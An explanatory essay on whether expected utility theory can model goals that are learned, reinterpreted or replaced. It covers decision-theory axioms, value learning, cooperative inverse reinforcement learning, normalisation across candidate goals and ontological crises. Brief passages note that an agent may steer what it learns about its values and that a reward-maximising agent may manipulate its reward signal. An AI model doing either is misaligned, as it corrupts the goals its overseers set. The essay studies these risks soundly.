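# Whether expected utility theory can represent goals that are learned and reinterpreted

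## Expected utility, and three ways a goal can change

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent (a person, organisation, animal or machine) with a probability distribution over the ways the world could be and a utility function. The utility function gives each possible result of an action a number, higher for results the agent wants more. The agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers and chooses the highest-ranked one. Economists use the theory to model and predict choices, statisticians use it to design experiments, and philosophers use it to work out what it takes for someone's beliefs, wants and choices to be consistent with one another.

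In most applications of expected utility theory, the probabilities change as evidence comes in and the utility function stays fixed. People's aims are often less settled. Someone may set out to be a good parent without knowing quite what that involves, find out along the way, and after ten years mean something by "good parent" that they could not have put into words at the start. Decision theorists disagree about whether a probability function and a utility function can describe such an agent. So do researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies in the abstract what goal-directed systems are and how they behave.

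### States, outcomes and the formula

Suppose a trust exists to preserve "the island finch" and has money for only one of two plans. Captive breeding would save the bird with probability 0.9, but the survivors would be tame and could never live outside an aviary. Restoring the bird's habitat would save it in the wild with probability 0.6. If the chosen plan fails, the finch dies out.

A state is one complete way the world could be, in every respect that matters to the decision. An outcome is what an action leads to in a given state. The trustees are unsure whether breeding would work and whether restoration would work, which makes four states. If they treat the two questions as independent, the probabilities multiply:

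| State | Probability | If the trust breeds | If the trust restores habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans would work | 0.54 | tame survival | wild survival |
| Only breeding would work | 0.36 | tame survival | extinction |
| Only restoration would work | 0.06 | extinction | wild survival |
| Neither would work | 0.04 | extinction | extinction |

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, a(s) for the outcome of action a in that state, and u for the utility function. The expected utility of the action is then

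EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Let the trustees' utilities be 1 for wild survival, 0.5 for tame survival and 0 for extinction. Breeding scores (0.54 + 0.36) × 0.5 = 0.45. Restoration scores (0.54 + 0.06) × 1 = 0.6. So the trust should restore the habitat, even though breeding is much the likelier way to keep some finches alive.

The verdict hangs on the 0.5. Had the trustees put tame survival anywhere above two-thirds, breeding would have won.

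### Where the numbers come from

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived such numbers from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The finch trustees can do the same by asking what chance of wild survival, with extinction as the alternative, they would consider as good as certain tame survival. If the answer is an even chance, tame survival gets 0.5.

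That procedure assumes that the trustees judge lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the assumption with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms will choose as an expected utility maximiser would. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) gives the axioms in the form below in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. A, B and C are lotteries, A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, A ≽ B means it prefers A or is indifferent, and pA + (1−p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

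1. Completeness. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The trustees can compare any two prospects.
2. Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. However much the trustees dread extinction, they will give up certain tame survival for a good enough chance of wild survival, and refuse if the chance is poor enough.
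4. Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides does not reverse a preference.

An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This theorem has been proved, though philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must obey all four axioms.

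The finch case shows why it works. Breeding gives a 0.9 chance of tame survival. The trustees consider tame survival exactly as good as an even chance of wild survival or extinction, so by independence they can swap one for the other inside the lottery. Breeding is then equivalent to a 0.45 chance of wild survival and a 0.55 chance of extinction. Restoration gives a 0.6 chance of wild survival and a 0.4 chance of extinction. Both plans are now lotteries over the same two outcomes, so the trustees only have to see which gives the higher chance of wild survival, the better outcome. Those chances, 0.45 and 0.6, are the plans' expected utilities.

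The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the utility scale is arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does u′ = au + b, where a is now any positive number and b is any number, and no other function does. For example, multiplying the trustees' utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives the three outcomes utilities of 120, 70 and 20. The expected utility of breeding is then 65 and that of restoration is 80, so restoration still ranks higher. But the claim that restoration is "a third better" than breeding is true of 0.6 and 0.45 and false of 80 and 65, so it doesn't describe the trustees' preferences. Every such rescaling does preserve comparisons between differences in utility, so the step from extinction to tame survival remains as large as the step from tame to wild. The order of the outcomes alone doesn't determine which plan is better. Utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 keep the outcomes in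 the same order but give breeding the higher expected utility, 0.72 to 0.6.

Because the scale is arbitrary, one trustee's 0.5 can't be compared with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the traveller's ranking of cities fits both someone who would be delighted to go to Cardiff and someone who thinks it is only the least bad option. The same problem arises for a single agent when it is unsure of its goal and has to weigh one utility function against another.

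### What Savage added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. A trust deciding about finches has only its own opinion of the chances. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Suppose a trustee can choose between winning a prize if breeding would work and winning the same prize if restoration would work. A trustee who prefers to bet on breeding thinks it is more likely to succeed. Savage derived a full set of comparative probabilities from such choices. He proved that if an agent's preferences over actions satisfy his axioms, then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point, represents those preferences.

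The result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it requires more assumptions. Savage's agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an action that yields wild survival even in the state where neither plan would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports Luce and Suppes's objection to this requirement, with the example of an action that brings everyone total bliss in a state where a meteor wipes out humanity. An outcome must also have the same value in every state. The probabilities are unique only after we decide which outcomes have constant value across states. *State-Dependent Utilities* shows this with two currencies. If the exchange rate varies from state to state, fixed sums in both currencies cannot have constant value, and treating one or the other as constant gives different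 probabilities and utilities for equivalent preferences.

Two of Savage's modelling choices bear on goals that change. One is to treat any ignorance about what an action would lead to as ignorance about which state is the true one. In his example, a wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and her husband, who has offered to finish the omelet, must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. At first there are two states, one where the egg is good and one where it is rotten. If the husband also does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage divides each state according to whether it would, which gives four. One might try to treat ignorance about one's own goal in the same way.

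The other choice concerns time. Savage wrote that his theory "makes no formal reference to time". It treats a chain of decisions as one decision, made now, about a plan for all contingencies. He thought it ridiculous to ask anyone to plan a whole life, or even a picnic, this way, and recommended applying the theory to "small worlds" that leave out most distinctions. But the theorem concerns one preference ordering at one moment and contains no rule for how this year's ordering should relate to last year's.

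### Learning a goal, reinterpreting it, changing it

Much of what looks like a change of goal is only a change of belief. Suppose a new survey cuts the chance that restoration would work from 0.6 to 0.4. Restoration's expected utility falls to 0.4, below breeding's 0.45, so the trustees switch plans. *Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, distinguishes basic desires from derived ones, which depend on beliefs about how to get what one basically wants. In its example, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing about the free beer, all with the same basic desires. The trustees' wish to restore the habitat is likewise derived, and the survey changes it without changing their basic ranking of wild survival, tame survival and extinction.

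Suppose the trustees realise they have never settled whether they care about wildness or only about numbers. If wildness matters, the utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. If only numbers matter, tame survival is as good as wild, so the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, and breeding has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.6 for restoration. The trustees might read the founder's letters, or visit an aviary and notice that a room full of tame finches doesn't move them. Either could settle the question without changing anyone's estimate of what breeding or restoration would achieve. The trustees would then be learning a goal, which means gaining evidence about what one's goal is or should be.

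A different problem arises if geneticists find that "the island finch" is two lineages, one in the hills and one on the shore, which do not interbreed. The words of the trust's purpose stay the same, and the trustees remain loyal to them. But "wild survival" turns out to cover several outcomes, since both lineages might survive, or only the hill birds, or only the shore birds, and the old utility function assigns one number to all of them. Suppose restoration would help only the shore birds, while breeding could include both lineages and still counts for 0.5. If the survival of the shore lineage alone in the wild is worth the full 1, restoration still wins. If it is worth less than 0.75, breeding wins. The discovery splits an outcome the trustees had already scored, besides any shift in probability it causes, and they must decide what their purpose requires of the resulting outcomes. Reinterpreting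 a goal means keeping its description while changing what one takes it to require. Savage's small worlds also group finer possibilities together, but his agent knows of the distinction and sets it aside, whereas the trustees did not know there was one.

Alternatively, after some years on the island, the trustees may come to care about the whole forest instead of the finch. They would once have scored a plan that saves the forest but loses the finch at 0, and now they score it near the top. They have replaced their old goal with a new one. They have discovered nothing about the founder's wishes, and the new goal is not a reading of "preserve the island finch". The change is bad by the old utility function, because trustees who care about the forest will do less for the finch.

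The boundaries between these kinds of change are debatable. A trustee might insist that they had loved the forest all along and that the finch merely stood for it, which would make the change a discovery. Much of the disagreement is about how often such redescriptions are honest.

### What "represent" could mean

Whether expected utility theory can represent such trustees also depends on what we require of a representation. The weakest requirement is that it match the agent's choices. Bales distinguishes agents that calculate with explicit probabilities and utilities from agents that merely act as if they did, and the representation theorems establish only that an agent acts as if it did. Many economists require nothing more. Thoma (2021) calls their view the behavioural interpretation in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. On this view, preferences are convenient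 redescriptions of what an agent chooses or would choose, and utilities redescribe the preferences. A short record of choices is easy to match. For example, the trust's one past choice of restoration is consistent with any utility for tame survival below two-thirds.

We can also require the utility function to predict choices that nobody has seen yet. If the trustees have also revealed that they would exchange tame survival for an even chance of wild survival, an observer can predict that they will abandon restoration once its chance of success drops below 0.45. Bales, who writes about forecasts of advanced AI, treats the usefulness of such predictions as a separate premise because it does not follow from the theorem. This matters when goals change, because an observer who waits to see what the trustees do about the two lineages and then chooses utilities to fit has not predicted anything.

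The most demanding standard is that the utilities capture the agent's reasons. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, give an everyday example in which Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that there is some at Starbucks and none in the office. Philosophers tend to read decision theory this way, treating credences and utilities as psychologically real states, in Okasha's terms (*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, 2015). The theorems do not establish this reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented, with other functions, as failing to, so something besides the theorem has to favour the first description. Thoma raises a further difficulty. Utilities attach to finely described outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a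 day when one is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. People's reasons are coarser ("I wanted coffee"), and Thoma argues that one can at best infer them from the pattern of preferences. If that is right, even a perfectly predictive utility function for the finch trust would not by itself explain why the trustees care about tameness.

There are five views of goals like the trustees'. The first is that learning a goal is learning a fact, so an agent can spread its probability over several candidate utility functions and shift it as evidence comes in. The second is that an agent can translate a goal into a new picture of the world, using a rule that carries the old utilities over to the new outcomes when, say, one finch becomes two. The third, held by followers of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that utilities attach to propositions, such as "the finch survives", so an agent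 can value something without first scoring every complete world. The fourth is that some changes of goal, perhaps including the turn to the forest, are not updates on evidence at all. The fifth is that giving each outcome a numerical score leaves out what the trustees mean by preserving the finch.

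## The view that learning a goal is learning a fact

The finch trustees do not know whether breeding would work, so they give it a probability. If they also do not know whether they care about the finches' wildness or only about how many finches there are, they can give that a probability too. On this view they need nothing more, because a goal that someone has yet to work out is an unknown like any other, and evidence bears on it in the same way.

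The trustees have two candidate utility functions, meaning utility functions that they think may be the right one: the wildness function, which gives tame survival 0.5, and the numbers function, which gives it the full 1. Write θ for a candidate, u_θ for its utilities, and P(s, θ) for the probability that s is the true state and θ the right candidate. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(s, θ) · u_θ(a(s)),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a state with a candidate. This is the ordinary formula with larger states. As Savage did with the omelet, the trustees divide each state in two, here according to whether wildness matters, which turns four states into eight. A single function scores each outcome in each of the eight, and it never changes. Only the probabilities move.

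Suppose the trustees put even odds on the two candidates and think that the answer doesn't affect which plan would work. Breeding scores 0.9 on the numbers function and 0.45 on the wildness function, for an average of 0.675. Restoration scores 0.6 on both. The trust should choose breeding unless the probability that wildness matters rises above two-thirds.

Now let the trustees visit an aviary. If the numbers function is right, they have an 80% chance of feeling delight at a room full of tame finches. If the wildness function is right, the chance is 20%. They feel nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that wildness matters rises from 0.5 to

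0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Breeding now scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.54, so the trust restores the habitat instead. Holders of this view would say that the trustees found out something about values they had all along, though an onlooker might say that those values had changed.

Different users of the model have taken the "right" candidate to be the function that predicts how much someone will enjoy a thing, the function that describes what another person wants, or the true moral theory. For the trust, it might be what the founder had in mind. The philosopher David Lewis argued against treating desire as a belief about what is good, but an agent can hold probabilities over candidates without treating desire that way.

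### What it is worth to find out

Suppose that before the aviary visit someone had offered to tell the trustees which candidate was right. If they learned that only numbers matter, they would breed and score 0.9. If they learned that wildness matters, they would restore and score 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the answer is worth 0.075 more than the 0.675 they would expect without it. The aviary visit is worth less because it gives weaker evidence. Half the time they feel delight and breed, for an expected score of 0.81. The other half they feel nothing and restore, for 0.6. The average is 0.705, so the visit is worth 0.03.

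The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". In their model, a person predicts how much they will enjoy something, tries it, compares the experience with the prediction and revises by Bayes' rule. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes early exploration as an investment in information. The more someone explores at the start, the sooner they know their own utility function. So if there will be many more dinners, it can be rational to order a dish one expects to like slightly less than the usual one.

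Software that makes choices for people faces the same trade-off. Asking users what they want takes up their time, and some answers would not change what the software should do. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier therefore treats the choice of questions as a decision problem that weighs the effort of asking against the quality of the eventual decision. In the finch case, no question about wildness can be worth more than 0.075. If the burden of asking would exceed that value however the trust asked, it should breed without asking.

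Uncertainty about one's future tastes can also show in choices made beforehand. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. A diner who doesn't know whether they will feel like salad or steak may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only salad and to one that serves only steak. Someone sure of wanting steak would gain nothing from the salad. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use a later form of the theory, due to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in which the value of a menu A is

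V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max U_s(p),

where s now stands for a possible future taste, μ(s) for its probability, and the maximum is over the items p on the menu. For the trustees, a menu with only breeding on it is worth 0.675, a menu with only restoration 0.6, and a menu with both 0.75, provided they settle the wildness question before they must pick. The premium for keeping both plans open is the same 0.075. Kreps's contribution was to go from the choices to the tastes. When preferences over menus meet certain conditions, an observer can describe the chooser as someone with several possible future utility functions, without having asked about any of them.

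### Fixed tastes and changing behaviour

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker propose that tastes stay the same over a lifetime and hardly differ between people, and that people's behavior changes because prices, incomes and skills change.

Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that people want "music appreciation", which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, and people consume more of it even though their utility function hasn't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria. The same euphoria then requires more heroin and costs more. A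 user whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost will take more heroin, though he gets less euphoria than before.

For the trust, this would mean that years on the island made the trustees better at appreciating forests. They always wanted natural beauty, for example, and the forest has become the easiest way for them to get it. Nobody in this account is uncertain about a goal or learns one, so it differs from Cyert and DeGroot's theory, though both defend a fixed utility function.

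Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis has no direct proof and say economists should judge it by its usefulness. It does yield predictions, such as that a tax should reduce consumption of a harmfully addictive good only a little and of a beneficially addictive good a lot. But economists derive such predictions from market prices and quantities. The finch trust's trustees have changed their minds once, about something nobody sells, and whatever they had done, an observer could have explained it afterward by positing a constant wish for natural beauty. Being able to redescribe the change this way is therefore weak evidence that the redescription is true.

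### Machines that learn what to value

In artificial intelligence the idea became a design. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which the LessWrong wiki page *Value learning* summarises, proposes giving a machine a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for assigning them probabilities, instead of one utility function at the start. Let h be a complete history, the whole sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to some final time. In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a that maximises

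Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

The agent considers each history that could follow from the action. It scores the history with every utility function in the pool, weights each score by the probability that function would have given all the evidence in that history, and then averages over histories. A finch-saving machine of this kind would consider futures in which it has read the founder's letters, and it would score those futures by what it would believe after reading them.

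Dewey's formula gives the same answer as averaging over candidate utility functions, as the trustees did, if both of its probabilities come from one consistent distribution and the agent's actions don't affect which utility function is right. Dewey's rule does not guarantee these conditions, and an agent that can influence P(U | h) may benefit from steering what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses this danger.

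*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the fact to be learned as a fact about another person. It models a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns about it by watching what the human does. Its objective throughout is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This doesn't require the robot to take on the human's desires. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person without coming to want coffee.

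In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that assumes the human is doing what is best in isolation will infer that θ is above a half. If it started with no opinion about θ, it will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The human does better to make one paperclip and one staple. This reduces the immediate reward by 0.04, but a robot that expects teaching infers that the human cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

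Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that any such game reduces to a decision problem for a single agent with partial information, in which each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ. In this formal version of the fact-learning view, the human's goal is one more hidden fact about the world, and the robot can act optimally using only the visible state and its beliefs about that goal. The theorem holds because θ is static, meaning that the human never reconsiders the goal and the set of possible values is fixed from the start.

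### The candidates need a common scale

The trustees' average of 0.675 depends on a comparison that they never made. If we multiply the wildness function by 10, so that wild survival gets 10, tame survival 5 and extinction 0, it still represents the same preferences. But at even odds breeding now scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.7, and restoration scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.3. The trust should now restore the habitat, even though nobody has learned anything and no probability has changed.

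Any multiplier above 2 reverses the decision. Adding a constant to either function doesn't affect the decision, because it raises both plans equally. The average is meaningful only if someone specifies how the gap between extinction and wild survival if wildness matters compares with the same gap if only numbers matter. Neither function contains that information. Boutilier (2003) calls the average over candidates "expected expected utility" and warns that it is sensitive to how one writes each utility function. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one moral theory counts in utils and another in micro-utils, the second gets a million times the weight it should.

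The trustees could try to set the rate themselves by saying how sure they would have to be that wildness matters before they gave up on breeding. The multiplier is 1 if they answer two-thirds and 10 if they answer one-sixth. This is the method that gave tame survival its 0.5, now applied across candidates, and it will always produce a scale if the trustees' answers obey the axioms. But the trustees have to know how they want to hedge before they can answer, so the method can't tell them how to hedge.

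It also can't separate probability from scale. Even odds with a multiplier of 10 lead to the same choices as a probability of 10/11 for the unmultiplied wildness function, so an observer can't tell trustees who half believe that wildness matters enormously from trustees who are nearly certain that it matters moderately. Sadowski notes in *Contingent Preference for Flexibility* that the standard models of menu choice have the same defect, and removes it by letting choices between menus depend on ordinary observable events and using the probabilities of those events to calibrate the rest of the model. Ahn and Sarver instead use later choices from the menu. The share of occasions on which the diner orders steak reveals the probability of the steak-loving taste, and preferences over menus then reveal how much each taste matters. This works for someone who dines out every week, but not for a trust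 that settles its purpose once, because a single choice generates no frequencies.

Ahn and Sarver mention another approach, which assumes that money has the same utility whatever one's tastes turn out to be. Prices can then be used to compare utilities across tastes. But *State-Dependent Utilities* showed with its two-currency example that the result depends on which currency is assumed to have constant utility. A trustee may well also think that money matters less if wildness matters more.

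Philosophers met the same difficulty in asking how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Several have proposed reading the scale off the functions themselves. Ted Lockhart's rule gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare it with rules that equalise some other statistic. Taking the three finch outcomes as the options, the rules give the wildness function these multipliers:

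| What the rule makes equal | Multiplier for the wildness function |
|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1 |
| Distance from mean to best | 0.67 |
| Distance from worst to mean | 1.33 |
| Variance | 1.15 |

All four are below 2, so all four favour breeding. But this agreement depends on using the three outcomes as the reference set, and that choice needs a justification. Lockhart's own rule compares only the options in the decision at hand. The two plans differ by 0.3 on the numbers function and by 0.15 on the wildness function, so making these differences equal doubles the wildness function, and the plans tie. With two options and even odds, Lockhart's rule produces a tie whenever the two functions disagree, however unequal the stakes.

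MacAskill and colleagues prove that any rule of this sort, when applied afresh to each decision, can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In each pairwise choice, the rule makes the distance between the options the same for every candidate, so the option that two of the three prefer wins. MacAskill and colleagues therefore fix the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might face. They tentatively favour equal variance because it follows from two different ways of formalising the idea that each theory should have an equal say. That may be fair to moral theories that one has no other basis for comparing, but it is less clear why a trust should give its candidate goals an equal say. A trustee might think that little is at stake if only numbers matter, and the rule would override that opinion.

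Refusing to compare candidates at all also has a drawback. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who finds two theories equally likely and is about to get news that will raise the probability of one of them to, say, 0.6. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. If they always follow the more probable theory, they will take the first option whichever theory the news favours. Judged in advance by either theory, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4. The plan is therefore worse according to both theories, and we can show this without comparing a unit of one with a unit of the other. Gustafsson argues that equalising variances can go wrong in the same way.

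Even on an agreed scale, extreme scores can dominate the result. Suppose the trustees give a probability of one in a thousand to a utility function on which captivity is an atrocity and tame survival scores −1,000. That lowers the expected utility of breeding by 0.9, enough for the trustees to reject it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) offers two alternatives to the plain average, one that trims the most extreme scores and one based on the median. Both limit how much a single candidate can affect the result, but they too assume that the candidates already share a scale.

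The trustees must also use the same probabilities for every option they compare. A 0.6 chance of wild survival scores higher than a 0.5 chance under both candidates. But if the trustees judged the 0.5 plan by the multiplied wildness function and the 0.6 plan by the numbers function, the worse plan would score 5 and the better one 0.6. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that methods which let context shift the probabilities freely enough can override a unanimous ranking in this way.

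So the fact-learning view needs something that isn't a probability and that no observation supplies. This is a minor problem in the finch case, because both candidates have the same best and worst outcomes, and it is natural to set the utilities of those outcomes at 1 and 0. If the trustees had been torn between the finch and the forest, the candidates would not have shared a best and worst outcome to fix the scale.

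### Behaviour alone does not fix the goal

If a goal is a fact, it should be possible to discover it, and the obvious evidence for an outside observer is the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little an observer can infer about the goal from behaviour if the agent may be irrational. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

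For every reward function, there is a planner that fits the agent's policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π regardless. A trust that has restored the finch's habitat might value wildness and pursue it competently, value nothing and restore habitats out of habit, or hate wild finches and consistently act against its own goals. All three descriptions fit everything the trust does. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help.

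One would expect simplicity to rule out the silly descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the reverse. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the silly pairs contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a human being, with real values and a realistic set of biases, is longer. And the account on which the person wants the exact opposite, and plans in exactly the opposite way, is longer than the realistic one by little more than two minus signs. (The measure depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language to favour the realistic account, so the result is for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define.)

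This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to work out human values by watching, but it is a weaker objection to the view that learning a goal is learning a fact. A Bayesian never infers anything from data alone. The 80% and 20% chances of delight that the trustees used in the aviary already contained an assumption about how caring about wildness shows itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human plays the game well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) loosens the assumption of human rationality, and its robot still learns because it has another model of how the human's goal leads to action. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, would solve the problem. They think that people must share many of them, since people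 often agree about when someone is being irrational.

It doesn't help much that the trustees can introspect or read what the founder wrote. To an observer, a letter is one more thing the founder did, and a planner that makes people misreport their values will fit it as well as one that makes them report honestly. The theorem shows that the evidence can't pick out the goal without a rule that links evidence to candidate goals.

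### The rule that links evidence to value

That rule stays fixed in every version of the model. The trustees' 80% and 20% never change, nor does Dewey's P(U | h). An agent can become certain that wildness matters, but it can't conclude that it was wrong to treat delight in an aviary as evidence about its values. People do seem to discover such things. Someone might stop trusting their own enthusiasms, or decide that the founder's wishes were never binding.

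Defenders can reply that the trustees should be uncertain about the rule as well. Suppose the founder's letters keep mentioning wild finches. On a plain reading, each mention is twice as likely if wildness matters. On a suspicious reading, the founder mentioned wild birds to charm donors, and each mention is twice as likely if only numbers matter. The trustees give the plain reading a probability of 0.8 and start with even odds on wildness. After five mentions, the probability that wildness matters is 0.78, and further mentions bring it closer to 0.8 but never above it. This is because the letters are equally strong evidence for two combinations, "wildness matters and the plain reading is right" and "only numbers matter and the suspicious reading is right". So even with the rule inside the model, the trustees' eventual belief about wildness depends on the probability they first gave to the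 plain reading.

Other evidence could break the tie, such as a diary the founder never meant anyone to see. But the diary is evidence only if the trustees assume something about what people write in diaries. If they learned that assumption from other evidence, they relied on a further assumption to do so, and eventually they reach one they did not learn.

Defenders can fairly reply that ordinary learning also starts from an assumption about how evidence relates to fact. A Bayesian who forecasts rain begins with a view about how clouds and rain go together, and nobody concludes that rain isn't a fact. The comparison holds only up to a point, because the forecaster can test a rule for reading clouds by seeing whether it rains, which doesn't depend on the rule. Cyert and DeGroot's diner has a similar check, because the dinner is either enjoyable or it isn't. So does the robot, as long as the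 human can tell it that it has made the wrong thing. But the trustees can restore the habitat and count the wild finches ten years later without seeing anything that would show they had been wrong about whether wildness mattered.

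## The view that a goal can be translated into a new picture of the world

The fact-learning model lets the trustees be unsure which utility function is right, but every candidate scores the same three outcomes: wild survival, tame survival and extinction. Once geneticists find that the island finch is two lineages, neither the wildness function nor the numbers function has a score for a future in which only the shore birds survive. Bayes' rule can't supply one, because it only moves probability between the existing candidates, and none of them scores that future.

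Other theorists think the trustees should translate their goal. The trustees have a utility function over the old outcomes and need a rule for converting it into one over the new outcomes. Peter de Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. "Ontology" here means a world-model, and an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the world-model in which its utility function is defined. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can now predict the world better, but it has no way to tell how well a predicted state meets its goal.

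One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the reward signal only stands in for the changes the builders want in the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

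### De Blanc's map from new states to old

De Blanc wants programmers to write a utility function once, for a world-model they understand, and to have a procedure translate it into any other world-model the agent might adopt. The paper covers the case of one old model and one new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the new state produces an observation. The two models can be compared because they share the same possible actions and observations.

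The translation runs backwards, from new states to old ones, because the utility function can score only old states. For each new state t, a map φ gives a probability distribution over the old states s. The new utility function is then

U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · U_old(s).

A new state that corresponds to a single old state gets that state's utility, and one that resembles several old states gets a weighted average of their utilities. For example, if the trustees mapped "only the shore birds survive" to wild survival with weight 0.7 and to extinction with weight 0.3, its utility would be 0.7.

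The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical in structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Computer scientists call this mutual simulation bisimulation. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.

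De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as Q becomes a worse guide to events that follow P. Write T^x for a model's table of transition probabilities under action x, and A for its table of observation probabilities. The procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σ_x D(T_new^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T_old^x φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + Σ_x D(T_old^x ‖ φ T_new^x φ⁻¹) + D(A_old ‖ A_new φ⁻¹),

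where D for two tables is the sum of the divergences of their columns. Utility appears nowhere in this formula. The procedure picks the map that preserves predictions best, and only afterwards applies the old utility function to it.

### The corridor with a fifth place

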